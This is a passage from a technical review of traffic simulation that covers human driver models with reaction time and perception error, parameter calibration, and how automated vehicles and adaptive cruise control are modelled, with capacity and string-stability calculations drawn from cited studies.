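where $l$ is the vehicle length. With 5 m cars, the example values give about 2,100 vehicles per hour. Traffic Flow Dynamics lists 1.0 s as a typical motorway headway for the IDM, whereas Kesting and colleagues use 1.5 s for cars and Treiber and colleagues 1.6 s. Changing the headway from 1.5 to 1.0 s, with everything else the same, raises the capacity to almost 3,000 vehicles per hour, an increase of 41% before a single automated vehicle has joined the road.

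## Reaction time, perception errors and differences between drivers

The car-following rules already include one human characteristic, the preferred headway. Most of them leave out reaction time, misjudgement and the habit of looking past the car in front, so modellers have to add these. *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, by Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, adds them through the Human Driver Model, which extends any rule that computes acceleration from speed, gap and closing speed. The paper applies the model to the IDM.

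### Late and inaccurate information

A simulated driver reacts late if the rule receives old inputs. With a reaction time $T'$, the acceleration becomes

$$\frac{dv}{dt}(t) = f\big(s,\;v,\;\Delta v\big)\Big|_{\,t-T'}$$

where $f$ is the original rule. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, the leader starts to brake at 3 m/s², and $T'$ is 1 s. For one second the follower carries on as before, while the leader loses 3 m/s and the gap shrinks by 1.5 m.

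A driver's reaction time is a physical limit and can differ from the headway the driver prefers. The simulation step is separate from both, although modellers sometimes treat it as a reaction time. Treiber and colleagues found that a step of 2 s had about the same effect as a reaction time of 1 s, which makes sense because a driver's information is then 1 s old on average. Steps below 0.2 s all gave practically the same results.

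Perception errors enter as distortions of the gap and the closing speed. Drivers can read their own speed from the dashboard, so the model leaves that exact:

$$s^{\text{est}} = s\,e^{V_s w_1}, \qquad \Delta v^{\text{est}} = \Delta v + s\,r_c\,w_2$$

The error strengths are $V_s$ = 5% and $r_c$ = 0.01 per second. $w_1$ and $w_2$ are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a gap of 30 m, a typical error is 1.5 m in the distance and 0.3 m/s in the closing speed. At 100 m, the typical errors are 5 m and 1 m/s.

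Real misjudgements last. Someone who thinks the car ahead is further away than it is will probably still think so a second later. Treiber and colleagues therefore let each random number change only gradually:

$$w_{\text{new}} = k\,w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\sqrt{2\Delta t/\tau}$$

where $k = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$ is the share of the old value that survives a step of length $\Delta t$, $\eta$ is a fresh random draw, and $\tau$, the time over which errors persist, is 20 s. With a step of 0.1 s, each value keeps 99.5% of the previous one and receives a small random push. A driver who overestimates the gap by 5% will on average still overestimate it by 4.8% after one second and by 1.8% after twenty. Treiber and colleagues call this a Wiener process. Strictly it is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, because the errors drift back towards zero, whereas a true Wiener process wanders off without limit.

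Krauss's rule, by contrast, draws a new random number at each step. When Treiber and colleagues replaced their persistent errors with this kind of momentary noise, applied directly to the acceleration, the traffic patterns hardly changed. A study of traffic flow can therefore probably use momentary noise instead of persistent errors. There is more reason to keep persistent errors in a function test, because a driver who underestimates the closing speed for ten seconds can get into a situation that would not arise if the errors changed rapidly and averaged out.

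### Looking ahead

Simulated drivers perform much worse than real ones if a model only delays their inputs and adds noise. According to Treiber and colleagues, the IDM and similar models produce crashes and unrealistic traffic once drivers react as slowly as people do, about one second. But real drivers in dense traffic on German motorways most often keep headways of 0.9 to 1 s, and some follow at 0.3 s. They could not do this safely by watching only the car in front.

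The Human Driver Model adds two kinds of anticipation. In the first, drivers allow for their own delay. They know how large the gap was a moment ago and how fast it was closing, and extrapolate:

$$s' = \big[\,s^{\text{est}} - T'\,\Delta v^{\text{est}}\,\big]_{t-T'}$$

A driver with a reaction time of 1 s who last perceived a gap of 35 m, closing at 5 m/s, assumes the gap is now 30 m. This is correct if the leader has kept a steady speed. Drivers also estimate their current speed from their own acceleration, but do not extrapolate the accelerations of others, which people judge poorly.

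The second kind is looking several vehicles ahead. The model computes the IDM's braking term for each of the nearest $n_a$ vehicles and adds the results. In steady traffic the second vehicle ahead is twice as far away and counts a quarter as much as the first, and the third counts a ninth. The extra braking lengthens the steady gap by a factor

$$\gamma = \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n_a^2}}$$

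which is 1.21 for five vehicles and never exceeds 1.28. To keep gaps unchanged, Treiber and colleagues divide the headway and the standstill gap by $\gamma$.

They tested the model on a line of 100 cars with a desired headway of 1.5 s. The leader slowed from 15.34 to 14 m/s, and the line was *string stable* if this disturbance shrank as it passed back from car to car. When drivers watched only the car ahead, the line was string stable for reaction times up to 0.8 s. The limit rose to 1.3 s when they watched five cars, and crashes then occurred only above 1.8 s, longer than the cars' actual headway of 1.68 s.

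In a second experiment, on a 20 km road with a bottleneck, the model also corrected a known fault of the IDM, which produces stop-and-go waves that are too close together. With a reaction time of 1.1 s and five vehicles in view, the waves were further apart, as in recordings from the A9 motorway near Munich.

Treiber and colleagues conclude that human weaknesses and human foresight largely cancel out, which would explain why such simple rules reproduce real jams. But this depends on drivers being able to see several cars ahead. A driver with a reaction time of 1.2 s is within the stable range when watching five cars but outside it when watching only one, as may happen behind a lorry. A function test should include such cases, which an average over all drivers hides.

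### Why the same driver is sometimes slower

In the Human Driver Model, the modeller sets the reaction time and the size of perception errors in advance. Van Lint and Calvert (2018) object that such exogenous inputs cannot explain why a driver reacts quickly at one moment and slowly at the next. Their framework, presented in *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation*, computes the reaction time and the size of the errors from the driver's workload.

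The model has three layers. The top layer is an ordinary collision-free driving rule, which in the example is a variant of the IDM. The bottom layer tracks the mental effort each task takes, as a share of what a standard driver can supply. The middle layer converts this workload into reaction time, perception errors and changes in preference.

The calculation starts with *task saturation*, the total demand of all tasks divided by the driver's capacity:

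$$TS = \frac{TD_{\text{following}} + TD_{\text{distraction}}}{TC}$$

Following demands more effort at short headways. In the example of van Lint and Calvert, it takes half of a standard driver's capacity at headways above 3 s and all of it at very short ones. A crash on the opposite carriageway, which drivers slow down to look at, takes up to 0.8. *Situation awareness*, the driver's grasp of what is happening on the road, is complete up to a saturation of 0.8 and then falls in a straight line to 0.5 at a saturation of 2. The loss of awareness, $\varepsilon$, sets the reaction time $\tau$ and the perceived gap:

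$$\tau = \tau_p + \varepsilon \cdot 2\ \text{s}, \qquad s^{\text{perceived}} = (1 \pm \varepsilon)\,s$$

where $\tau_p$ is the driver's basic reaction time. Suppose following takes 0.7 of a standard driver's capacity and the crash scene 0.8. Saturation is 1.5, awareness falls to 0.71, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.29. The driver reacts 0.58 s later than usual and sees a gap of 30 m as either 39 m or 21 m. A less skilled driver with a capacity of 0.8 would react 0.9 s later in the same situation, so a single number represents differences in skill.

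The error in the closing speed has the same size and direction as the error in the gap. A driver who overestimates both by 29% therefore still judges the time to collision correctly, because the factor cancels out when the gap is divided by the closing speed. This misjudgement is rather benign, since the driver follows too closely but still recognises how urgent an approaching danger is.

The framework also lets overloaded drivers compensate by slowing down or lengthening their headway, following the psychologist Ray Fuller's theory that drivers keep risk at a level they accept. Van Lint and Calvert simulated the crash scene beside a 3 km single-lane road with different combinations of these effects, and found that several of them could produce the same congestion. Observing a jam is therefore not enough to tell whether the drivers were slow to react, misjudged distances or deliberately dropped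 back. The difference is large for a vehicle under test, because a driver who drops back leaves more room than one who reacts late.

The main weakness is that the shapes of the curves and the values in them are, as van Lint and Calvert say themselves, arbitrary. Later research has started to fit them to data. Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, calibrated an IDM with task saturation on simulator data from normal and distracted driving and on recordings of everyday driving. *Car following and microscopic traffic simulation under distracted driving* reports simulator data in which drivers responded less to the car ahead while talking on the phone, and less still while texting. Rahmani and colleagues describe a more detailed model of the mind, which combines steering, glances at the surroundings and decisions in ACT-R,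 a general computer model of human thought.

### When the car does part of the driving

In *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation with automated vehicles*, Calvert and van Arem (2020) divide the tasks in a partly automated car between the driver and the software, because workload affects only the driver. The software follows the same IDM variant as the human drivers, but with a lag of 0.1 s instead of 0.6 s. The driver still has to monitor the software. Car-following takes 85% of the driver's usual effort when the system only assists, 50% when the driver must be ready to take over, and 25% at higher levels of automation. Awareness also falls when a driver has too little to do.

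Calvert and van Arem assume that responding to a request to take over from the car initially uses 1.2 times a standard driver's capacity, and that this demand then fades. If following the vehicle ahead uses another 0.6, saturation (total demand divided by capacity) is 1.8 and the driver's reaction time rises from 0.6 to about 1.2 s.

They simulated a car ahead making an emergency stop, with traffic at 35 m/s. The table gives the lowest time to collision for the partly automated car and for the manually driven car behind it:

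| Traffic (vehicles per hour) | Headway (s) | Partly automated car, after takeover (s) | Manual car behind it (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 1,200 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,500 | 2.4 | collision | no result |

When every car in the densest traffic was manual, the driver directly behind the braking car avoided a collision, with a lowest value of 1.5 s. The late reaction caused the collision, not misjudgement, because the simulated drivers underestimated gaps and this made them more cautious. The experiment shows how a takeover can fail but does not predict how often, because Calvert and van Arem chose several values arbitrarily and others to make the framework behave as they expected.

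Shared driving is hardest to model when the car controls its speed and the driver steers and changes lanes. The simulation then needs two models of perception, an exact one for car-following and one of human perception for everything else. In the Delft master's thesis *Transitioning to autonomous driving*, Poland (2024) recommends modelling perception this way in future work.

### Why the average driver misleads

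If $\tau$ in the Human Driver Model is extremely long, errors never fade. A driver who overestimates gaps then always does so by the same amount, and is indistinguishable from one who prefers shorter headways. Differences between drivers can therefore be seen as the limiting case of perception error, although modellers usually represent them more directly, by drawing each driver's parameters from a distribution. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019), for example, uses the Human Driver Model with reaction times drawn from a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.2 s.

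It is tempting to give everyone the average value instead. Take a line of 5 m cars at 20 m/s under the IDM, with the same example parameters as before, and compare a group in which every driver wants a headway of 1.5 s with one in which half want 1 s and half want 2 s:

| | All at 1.5 s | Half at 1 s, half at 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Flow (vehicles per hour) | 1,830 | 1,830 |
| Average gap (m) | 34.3 | 34.3 |
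| Shortest gap (m) | 34.3 | 23.6 |
| Room left after an emergency stop (m) | 10.3 | none |

The flow is the same in both groups because the steady gap grows by the same distance for each extra second of headway, so the long and short gaps average out exactly. In the last row, the leader brakes to a standstill and the follower brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 1.2 s, covering 24 m before the brakes act. Every driver in the uniform group stops in time, but in the mixed group the drivers at 1 s, who make up half the group, hit the car ahead. Detector counts and average speeds would be the same for both groups despite this difference in crashes.

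The equality holds only in steady traffic in one lane. With several lanes, the long gaps attract drivers from the next lane, and each cut-in forces someone to brake. According to earlier work that van Lint and Calvert cite, even a very simple rule can produce realistic stop-and-go waves if some drivers are timid and others aggressive. They also cite evidence that drivers differ in both the kind of rule that describes them best and its parameter values, and that a single driver's behaviour varies widely over time. A simulation that draws one set of values per driver at the start leaves out this variation over time.

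Drawing headways and reaction times independently can also create drivers who follow closely and react slowly. These drivers are especially likely to crash, and they may be rare on real roads if people who keep short headways tend to react quickly.

### Fitting the parameters

To calibrate the model of a single driver, a researcher takes a recording of two cars, lets the simulated follower drive behind the recorded leader, and adjusts the parameters to minimise an error such as

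$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{rec}}\right)^2}$$

the typical difference between the simulated and recorded gaps over $N$ time steps. Using speeds instead of gaps gives a different result. A follower who is always 0.1 m/s too fast has a tiny speed error, but after a minute is 6 m too close.

Many combinations of parameters fit equally well. If the recording shows steady driving at 20 m/s, with a gap of 34.3 m, the IDM can reproduce it with any of these drivers:

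| Headway (s) | Standstill gap (m) | Desired speed (km/h) | Vehicles watched | Where the driver would differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 2.0 | 120 | 1 | (reference) |
| 1.40 | 4.0 | 120 | 1 | stops 4 m behind others in a queue |
| 1.22 | 2.0 | 90 | 1 | drives at only 90 km/h on an empty road |
| 1.24 | 1.65 | 120 | 5 | brakes when a car further ahead slows down |

A recording can distinguish these drivers only if it includes a queue, an empty road or a disturbance further ahead. A fitted headway of 1.22 s may therefore not be the driver's preferred headway, and using it in another model or for another road is risky.

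A model that fits individual cars well may still simulate traffic incorrectly. In a recording of two cars, it is hard to distinguish a rule that amplifies a disturbance by 3% from one car to the next from a rule that reduces it by 3%. After 100 cars, the first rule has made the disturbance 19 times larger and causes a jam, while the second has reduced it to a twentieth and does not. An error of 0.1 s in headway also shifts capacity by about 6%. Fits to pairs of cars also leave out vehicles that cut in from the next lane.

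In December 2025, Hu and colleagues published a two-stage method that is meant to satisfy both levels. The first stage keeps the drivers' behavior unchanged and adjusts how many vehicles enter at each of 12 points, within 20% of the observed number, until the average density and the test car's average speed match the recording. Four possible values at each entrance give about 17 million combinations. Hu and colleagues simulated only 64, chosen so that they could measure the effect of each entrance separately.

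The second stage adjusts the drivers' behavioural parameters. It uses another 64 runs to find which ten of the 20 affect accuracy most. A search algorithm then tunes those ten over up to 15 rounds of 20 candidates each, minimising the sum of the relative errors in the headways of surrounding cars, the gaps in which the test car changed lanes, the gaps in which surrounding cars changed lanes, and the number of cut-ins.

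The final errors ranged from 9.0% to 27.4%, depending on the quantity. Hu and colleagues report a trade-off between matching individual vehicles and matching overall traffic, because a longer following distance can bring individual cars closer to the recording but reduce traffic volume. Compared with calibration to traffic flow alone, their method improved density and the test car's speed but was slightly worse on volume and average traffic speed. They report the vehicle-level gain as 83.53% in their results but 96.88% in their conclusion. The calibration targets and the data used to measure the errors came from the same drive, so the errors could be larger for another day or road.

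Hu and colleagues also repeated the selection of the ten parameters under different traffic patterns. More than 80% of the pairs of patterns had at least five of the ten in common, and all had at least three. They take this as a sign of consistency. The search did take a similar time in each case, but the results are less reassuring about driver behaviour. If as many as seven of the ten most important parameters can change with the traffic, some of them are probably proxies for other factors.

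### Driver models built for testing

Several recent projects build driver models specifically to test automated driving functions. Harth's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Development of Driver Behavior Models for Simulation-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), divides the driver model into perception, information processing and action, and includes reaction time and anticipation. Harth trained the model separately on data from different groups of drivers, rather than varying the parameters of one rule. He then ran it in a SUMO model of Ingolstadt, alongside automated vehicles that try to recognise each driver's type and adapt to it.

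BERTHA, a European research project, has released its driver models in an open-source repository for developers to use in virtual tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). The models also run in the CARLA simulator. One module uses machine learning to reproduce where drivers look and what they pay attention to, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Modelling holistic, personal, and cultural aspects of human driving* (2026), while others cover risk assessment and decisions. The Delft framework distinguishes between noticing, understanding and anticipating, but its worked examples reduce awareness to a single number. A gaze model can distinguish a driver looking at the mirror from one looking at a phone, even though both can have the same value in those examples.

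Distraction needs a similar refinement. *A Systematic Implementation and Validation of Distractions in TCI Traffic Models*, another Delft thesis, notes that earlier studies represented distraction differently, and proposes a common scheme that follows each distraction through three stages, starting with what triggers it. Poland's thesis also includes distraction, and simulates a motorway with an on-ramp and a mixture of automation levels. Congestion began earlier and dangerous following was rarer, largely because Poland assigned longer headways to the partly automated cars.

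Workload and awareness remain hard to measure. Calvert and van Arem found many experiments on how long a takeover lasts but few that measured the driver's workload and awareness in usable numbers. Road recordings show that a driver braked late, but not whether the cause was slow reactions, a misjudged gap or a glance at a phone. Simulators let researchers control the cause, though participants are in no real danger. CORDIS's *A model library of driving behaviours* describes how i4Driving, another European project, ran experiments on four driving simulators, varying age, gender, experience and lighting. Participants drove through long sequences of ordinary traffic instead of one staged emergency, so that researchers could compare the same person's behaviour across situations.

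## How the automated vehicle itself is represented

Modellers can check a simulated human driver against recordings of people. They have much less evidence for automated vehicles, because the types they most want to study do not exist yet and manufacturers keep the control software of existing ones secret. Modellers therefore largely choose how the automated vehicle behaves. Some change the parameters of a human driver model, some write an explicit control law, and a few connect real driving software to the traffic simulator.

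### A human model with new numbers

*An Approach for Handling Uncertainties Related to Behaviour and Vehicle Mixes* (Olstam, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) describes changing the parameters of a human driver model as one of the simplest and most common ways to represent an automated vehicle. Researchers typically shorten reaction times and gaps and narrow the spread of desired speeds. The method suits vehicles that nobody has built, because researchers can describe their unknown behaviour by how it differs from familiar human behaviour.

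It is unclear whether changing the parameters of a human driver model is enough to represent an automated vehicle, because the model's rules imitate people. The Wiedemann model in Vissim, for example, makes drivers respond only to changes that a person would notice, and a radar has no such threshold. The simulation also omits machine faults, such as a lag between the radar and the brakes, unless the modeller adds them.

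### An explicit control law

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) computes an acceleration from measured distance and speed, so a modeller can replace the human rule with a formula of that kind. Since the commercial formulas are secret, researchers fit simple ones to measurements. Shi and Li (2021), in *Empirical study on car-following characteristics of commercial automated vehicles*, used

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k\,(s - \Delta - \tau v)$$

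where $s$ is the gap, $v$ the car's speed, $\tau$ the time gap, $\Delta$ a fixed safety buffer and $k$ the strength of the correction. The car accelerates when the gap is longer than $\Delta + \tau v$ and brakes when it is shorter. For two Lincoln MKZ cars at their shortest headway setting, Shi and Li found $k$ = 0.10 per second squared, $\tau$ = 0.83 s and $\Delta$ = 4.83 m. At 20 m/s such a car settles at a gap of 21.4 m. If the gap is 5 m too short, it brakes at 0.5 m/s².

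The formula omits closing speed, so it represents emergencies poorly. In the earlier cut-in example, with a slower car suddenly 15 m ahead, this car would initially brake at only 0.64 m/s², compared with 22.7 m/s² for the IDM driver. If the formula continued to apply, the gap would shrink to less than 4 m before widening again. Shi and Li calculate that the law holds only for accelerations between about −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², and infer that the real system switches to harder braking beyond that. A fitted law like this can show how a line of cars with ACC handles gentle changes of speed, but it is unsuitable for testing cut-ins.

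Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) receives data on the leader's movements by radio, so it does not have to estimate them from radar readings. Simulated CACC vehicles usually keep shorter gaps and react more smoothly than those with ordinary adaptive cruise control.

### The real software in the loop

The most detailed method connects the actual driving software, or a model of the car with its sensors, engine and steering, to a traffic simulator that supplies the other vehicles. Unlike a formula for acceleration, this method can show how the car behaves when a sensor misses something or how it abandons a lane change halfway.

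Computing time limits the method to a few vehicles. As noted earlier, one simulated hour can take up to nine hours to compute. The software also represents one manufacturer's system at one date, so it is of little use for predicting traffic twenty years from now. If the traffic simulator passes exact positions to the planner instead of simulated camera or radar data, the simulation also leaves out perception errors.

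### The CoEXist driving logics

Olstam and colleagues, working in the European project CoEXist, chose the first method, arguing that the main characteristics of automated vehicles matter more for traffic flow than the details of each function. They extended Vissim where necessary and defined four driving styles, which they call *driving logics*.

A *rail-safe* vehicle follows a fixed path, as a tram does, and must be able to stop for anything that might enter it. If a pedestrian is walking at 1 m/s on a pavement one metre from the path, they could step into it within one second, so the vehicle may pass only at a speed from which it can stop in one second. Standing passengers tolerate braking of 1.2 m/s², which limits the vehicle to 1.2 m/s, slower than most people walk. With seated and belted passengers, the limit is 5 m/s (18 km/h).

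A *cautious* vehicle tries to avoid every accident for which its maker would be responsible. Olstam and colleagues expect legal responsibility to shift from drivers to manufacturers, which would give manufacturers a reason to build such vehicles. The vehicle assumes that other people follow the road code, but it always keeps enough distance to stop without a collision even if the vehicle ahead stopped instantly. This *brick wall stop distance* is 56 m at 30 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², or a headway of 1.9 s.

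The *normal* logic imitates an average driver with exact measurements and no randomness. The *all-knowing* logic predicts everyone's movements perfectly, keeps short gaps and can force its way in. Olstam and colleagues regard it as an extreme case that engineers will not achieve in the foreseeable future. In Vissim the logics come down to numbers like these, next to the program's defaults for human drivers:

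| | Human default | Rail-safe | Cautious | Normal | All-knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill gap (m) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Time gap (s) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Extra distance tolerated (m) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration from standstill (m/s²) | 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Share of the safety distance required for a lane change | 0.6 | n/a | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Cautious and rail-safe vehicles lengthen their time gap whenever it is too short to keep the brick wall distance. An all-knowing vehicle goes back to a 0.9 s gap when it follows a human driver.

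A track test with three Toyota Prius cars running software from TNO, a Dutch research institute, gives some support for the short gaps. With a radio link to the car ahead, the cars followed safely at 0.6 s or even 0.3 s. When the testers switched the link off, the following car dropped back to a much longer distance. Olstam and colleagues warn that the results may hold only for that control software. They had no field data for lane changes and derived those values from the descriptions of the logics.

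A simulated automated vehicle can use different driving logics on different types of road. Olstam and colleagues assume, for example, that an early automated car uses a cautious logic on motorways and main roads and is driven by a human on city streets. A later one uses an all-knowing logic on motorways, a normal logic in the city and a cautious logic where it shares space with pedestrians. They also assume that driving logics improve as the penetration rate rises, whereas most earlier studies gave automated vehicles the same behaviour at 10% as at 90%.

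The simulations then covered a one-lane road, a two-lane motorway with a gradient, a motorway with ramps and an approach to a traffic signal, with the share of automated vehicles rising in steps of 10%. Cautious vehicles lowered the maximum throughput as their share grew, and normal vehicles raised it. All-knowing vehicles raised it further on three of the roads. On the motorway with ramps, they raised it only about as much as normal vehicles did until their share reached 80%, because frequent lane changes disturbed the flow.

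The gain from the normal logic is somewhat doubtful. A normal vehicle has the same 0.9 s time gap as Vissim's default human, so the gain must come from removing human irregularity. At 30 m/s the default human drifts between 28.5 and 32.5 m behind the leader, while the normal vehicle stays at 28.5 m. With 5 m cars, that difference alone raises flow by about 6%. The gain therefore depends on the assumption that automated vehicles drive with perfect regularity, which recordings of a real one contradict.

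### What published studies assume

In *Modeling Automated Driving in Microscopic Traffic Simulations for Traffic Performance Evaluations*, Farah, Postigo and colleagues (2022) examined how simulation studies and field tests treat six influences on an automated vehicle: the authorities, the users, the vehicle's systems, its sensors, its radio links and the road. They found that assumptions and terminology differed enough to make results hard to compare.

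Many studies reduce the whole driving system to ACC or CACC. Few of these describe how the vehicle steers or changes lanes, and modellers often give it the same lane-change rule as the human drivers. The common distinction between "connected" and "non-connected" automated vehicles is often just the difference between CACC and ACC. Most studies also leave out the handover, so control passes from software to driver without the delay that Calvert and van Arem tried to model.

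Nearly all of these models assume that the sensors make no errors within their range, but they set that range differently, at 90, 120, 150 or 200 m. The range limits speed in models where the vehicle must be able to stop for an obstacle just out of sight. If it may brake at no more than 3 m/s², its top speed is 84 km/h with a range of 90 m and 125 km/h with a range of 200 m. The assumed range can therefore determine whether automated vehicles slow motorway traffic in the simulation.

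Simulations usually model radio links as free of loss and delay, an assumption Farah and colleagues call far from accurate. They describe a field test of five cars that combined cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) with cooperative merging and coordinated speeds. The line of cars damped disturbances better, but traffic performance differed considerably from what the testers had expected from simulations. They suspected that the road geometry and the quality of the radio connection caused the difference.

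### What the headway does to capacity

Headway is the assumption that affects flow most directly. The earlier capacity formula gives about 2,080 vehicles an hour for one lane of human drivers at a steady 30 m/s, with each driver keeping a 1.5 s headway plus 7 m for the vehicle's length and standstill gap.

For a mixture, the flow is 3,600 seconds divided by the average time per vehicle:

$$Q = \frac{3600}{\sum_r \rho_r h_r}$$

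Here $r$ stands for the type of pair, such as an automated vehicle behind a human driver, $\rho_r$ is the share of such pairs, and $h_r$ is the time between the two front bumpers. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, use the same formula. If half the vehicles are automated and the order is random, the results are:

| Headway of the automated vehicles | Average time per vehicle (s) | Flow (vehicles per hour) |
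|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s behind every vehicle | 1.28 | 2,810 |
| 0.6 s behind one another, 1.5 s behind a human driver | 1.51 | 2,390 |
| 2 s behind every vehicle | 1.98 | 1,815 |

With the same penetration rate and an otherwise unchanged simulated road, the result is 35% higher, 15% higher or 13% lower than the 2,080 for human drivers alone, depending on how the automated vehicle is represented.

The flow in the middle row also depends on the order of the vehicles. In a random order, a quarter of all vehicles are automated and follow another automated vehicle. If the two kinds alternate strictly, no automated vehicle follows another, and the flow stays at 2,080 vehicles an hour. If all the automated vehicles drive in one long block, the flow is nearly 2,810. Lyu and colleagues describe the order by a *clustering intensity* that runs from −1 for the most alternating arrangement through 0 for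 a random one to 1 for complete blocks. An intensity of 0.5 gives a flow of about 2,580.

An automated vehicle can use the short headway only if the vehicle ahead has a radio, which removes most of the benefit at low penetration rates. If 20% of vehicles are automated and the order is random, only 4% of all vehicles can use the short headway. Flow then rises by about 2%, compared with 12% if automated vehicles could follow any vehicle at 0.6 s. A study that gives every automated vehicle the short headway overstates the early gains about fivefold.

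### String stability

This calculation holds only while the flow stays steady, which depends on *string stability*, the property that a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back through a line of vehicles. A car that settles behind a leader moving at constant speed can still be part of an unstable line, in which each car slows a little more than the one ahead.

The ACC formula makes it possible to see where the limit lies. Suppose the leader's speed swings up and down $\omega/2\pi$ times a second. Once the pattern has settled, the size of the follower's swing divided by that of the leader's is

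$$G(\omega) = \frac{k}{\sqrt{(k-\omega^2)^2 + k^2\tau^2\omega^2}}$$

The swing grows when $G$ is above 1, which means that the expression under the root is smaller than $k^2$. Multiplying out and dividing by $\omega^2$ leaves

$$\omega^2 < k\,(2 - k\tau^2)$$

Slow swings therefore grow and fast ones fade. The line is string stable, with no swing growing at any frequency, only when $k\tau^2$ is at least 2. A longer time gap or a stronger correction helps, though passengers may find a stronger correction uncomfortable. With the fitted $k$ of 0.10, the time gap would have to be about 4.5 s, or 134 m at 30 m/s, and other drivers would constantly pull into that gap. Shi and Li suggest that manufacturers knowingly accept instability because buyers notice a long gap every day, whereas instability appears only in a line of similar cars.

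### Commercial cruise control on the road

To test this, Shi and Li drove the two Lincolns behind an Audi whose speed alternated between 50 and 55 mph (22 and 25 m/s), and compared the speed swings of the last car with those of the first. The swings grew at all four headway settings. The flows in the table are calculated from Shi and Li's fitted values for a lane containing only such cars at about 24.5 m/s:

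| Headway setting | Time gap $\tau$ (s) | Flow (vehicles per hour) | Average swing of third car relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 0.83 | 2,930 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 2,260 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 1,850 | 1.31 |
| 4 (longest) | 2.17 | 1,500 | 1.18 |

Lane capacity can thus differ by nearly a factor of two for one model of car, depending on the setting the driver selects with a button on the steering wheel. The settings with the highest flow also amplify disturbances most, so the flow in the first row would probably not last.

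The fitted formula predicts the direction of these results well but not their size. At the shortest setting, the largest value of $G$ is 3.8, so two cars should enlarge a lasting swing almost fifteenfold. The largest ratio that Shi and Li measured was 1.55. Each test ran for only four cycles, but that explains only part of the difference. The main reason is probably that the formula omits closing speed, because a car that responds to closing speed corrects earlier. Shi and Li left it out because it raised the share of explained variation only from 0.87 to 0.90 at this setting. But a term that hardly affects the fit for one car's acceleration can have a large effect in a line of cars, so the required gap of 4.5 s is doubtful.

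Another car did much better in *Car-following behavior characteristics of adaptive cruise control vehicles based on empirical experiments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They put two identical electric cars with ACC behind a human driver, who slowed by 5 or 10 mph from three different speeds and then accelerated again, and obtained 93 usable cycles for the first ACC car. At the shortest headway setting, that car mostly amplified the slowdown, and at 35 mph its speed fell on average 0.43 m/s more than the leader's. At a medium setting it more often damped the disturbance, and at 65 mph its speed fell 0.39 m/s less than the leader's. The medium setting gives a headway of only about 1.4 s at 65 mph, measured from front bumper to front bumper. They could not use the longest setting because other drivers kept cutting in.

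Li and colleagues measured how long adaptive cruise control (ACC) took to start slowing after the leader did. The delay averaged 1.33 s at the short gap setting and 1.44 s at the medium one, similar to human drivers, and was shorter when the leader braked harder. Other tests they review found delays of 0.8 to 1.2 s for one car and 1.7 to 2.5 s in a line of five different cars. Idealised models assume much shorter delays. The plain Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) responds instantly, and Calvert and van Arem gave their automated car a lag of 0.1 s, less than a tenth of what Li and colleagues measured.

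Modellers also need care when they copy time gaps from such tests into a simulation, because each time gap was fitted together with a distance at zero speed. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to spacing against speed, which gave time gaps of 0.49 and 0.84 s and a front-to-front distance of 16 to 17 m at zero speed. If a modeller puts the 0.84 s into the capacity calculation with the usual 7 m, a lane where half the vehicles are automated carries 2,570 vehicles an hour. With the 16.3 m that was fitted with this time gap, the lane carries 2,310, which removes slightly more than half of the apparent gain over 2,080.

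Longer lines of ACC cars are less stable. In tests that Li and colleagues summarise, seven car models from two manufacturers all amplified disturbances, and in a line of seven identical cars each one braked more sharply than the one ahead. Dutch researchers drove seven ACC cars from four manufacturers over 500 km of public road and found that lines of more than three or four became unstable, with a risk of collision when the leader accelerated and then braked. These experiments contradict the simulation studies in which automated vehicles smooth traffic. The cars date from 2019 or earlier, though, and newer systems may behave differently.

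### How a Waymo vehicle follows

Commercial ACC leaves the driver responsible, so it may behave differently from a fully automated vehicle. In *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied Waymo's robotaxis using recordings of about 20 s each that the company first released in 2019. After removing lane changes, heavy vehicles and stops at signals, they had 196 cases of a Waymo vehicle following a human driver and 1,032 of one human driver following another.

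The Waymo vehicle took 2.42 s on average to respond to a change in the leader's speed, compared with 1.80 s for the human drivers. In a queue, the average distance from its front to the front of the car ahead was 10.0 m, compared with 7.9 m for the human drivers. The headway distributions that Hu and colleagues fitted imply a median of about 3.5 s for the Waymo vehicle and 2.7 s for people. The Waymo vehicle's time to collision never fell below 2 s while it was following.

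The slow response is less dangerous than it sounds, partly because response time here includes any deliberate delay. A car with a long gap can ignore a small change, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the Waymo vehicle delays its response on purpose. A modeller who entered 2.42 s as a pure reaction time, together with a normal headway, would create a much more dangerous vehicle than the real one.

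Hu and colleagues also fitted the IDM to each recording, after confirming with artificial data that 20 s is long enough to recover the desired headway. The Waymo vehicle had a longer desired headway and a longer minimum gap than human drivers, while its acceleration and braking parameters differed little. A smaller share of its following was string unstable, though this result comes from the fitted model and not from an observed line of cars. The longer headway and gap would reduce flow and might also dampen stop-and-go waves.

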